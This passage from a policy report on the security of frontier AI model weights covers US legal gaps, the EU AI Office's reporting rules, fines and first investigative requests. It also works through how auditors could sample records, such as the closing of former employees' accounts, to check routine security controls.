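The United States has no general federal law that sets security standards for frontier developers. The June 2026 presidential memorandum offers government help to companies that want it, and the "kill switch" that lawmakers proposed in July concerns shutting down dangerous models. Federal laws on trade secrets and espionage punish theft but don't require companies to guard against it. Securities rules from 2023 require listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and Microsoft announced the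 Russian break-in through such a filing in January 2024.

### How far an outsider can check

Companies that follow the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's security, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They must include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public may get only a summary. The report is due when the model goes on sale, so the AI Office may not see it during the months when the company is using the model internally and a thief would most want to steal the model.

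Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, a far stronger threat than California's $1 million.

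The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in some of them the office asked how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These powers are most useful for examining documents and models, but evaluating a model can't show whether a former employee still has a working account.

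An independent auditor with access to company records could find that out cheaply. Suppose the auditor picks 60 recent leavers at random and checks whether the company has removed their access. If the company fails to remove access for 5% of leavers, the chance of finding at least one failure is 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it fails for only 0.5%, the chance is 26%, so the auditor would need a much larger sample. Auditors can check hardware keys, overdue updates and approvals for access to weights in the same way.

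A sample of records cannot show whether the company would withstand an attack by a leading state, or whether a spy has already copied something unnoticed. Simulated attacks help with the first question, but they may fail only because the testers are less skilled than the state's spies. Companies could still publish audited figures for routine controls, such as how quickly they close the accounts of departing staff. Customers and regulators could then see whether a company does what it promised in its framework, and the figures would be of little use to a thief.
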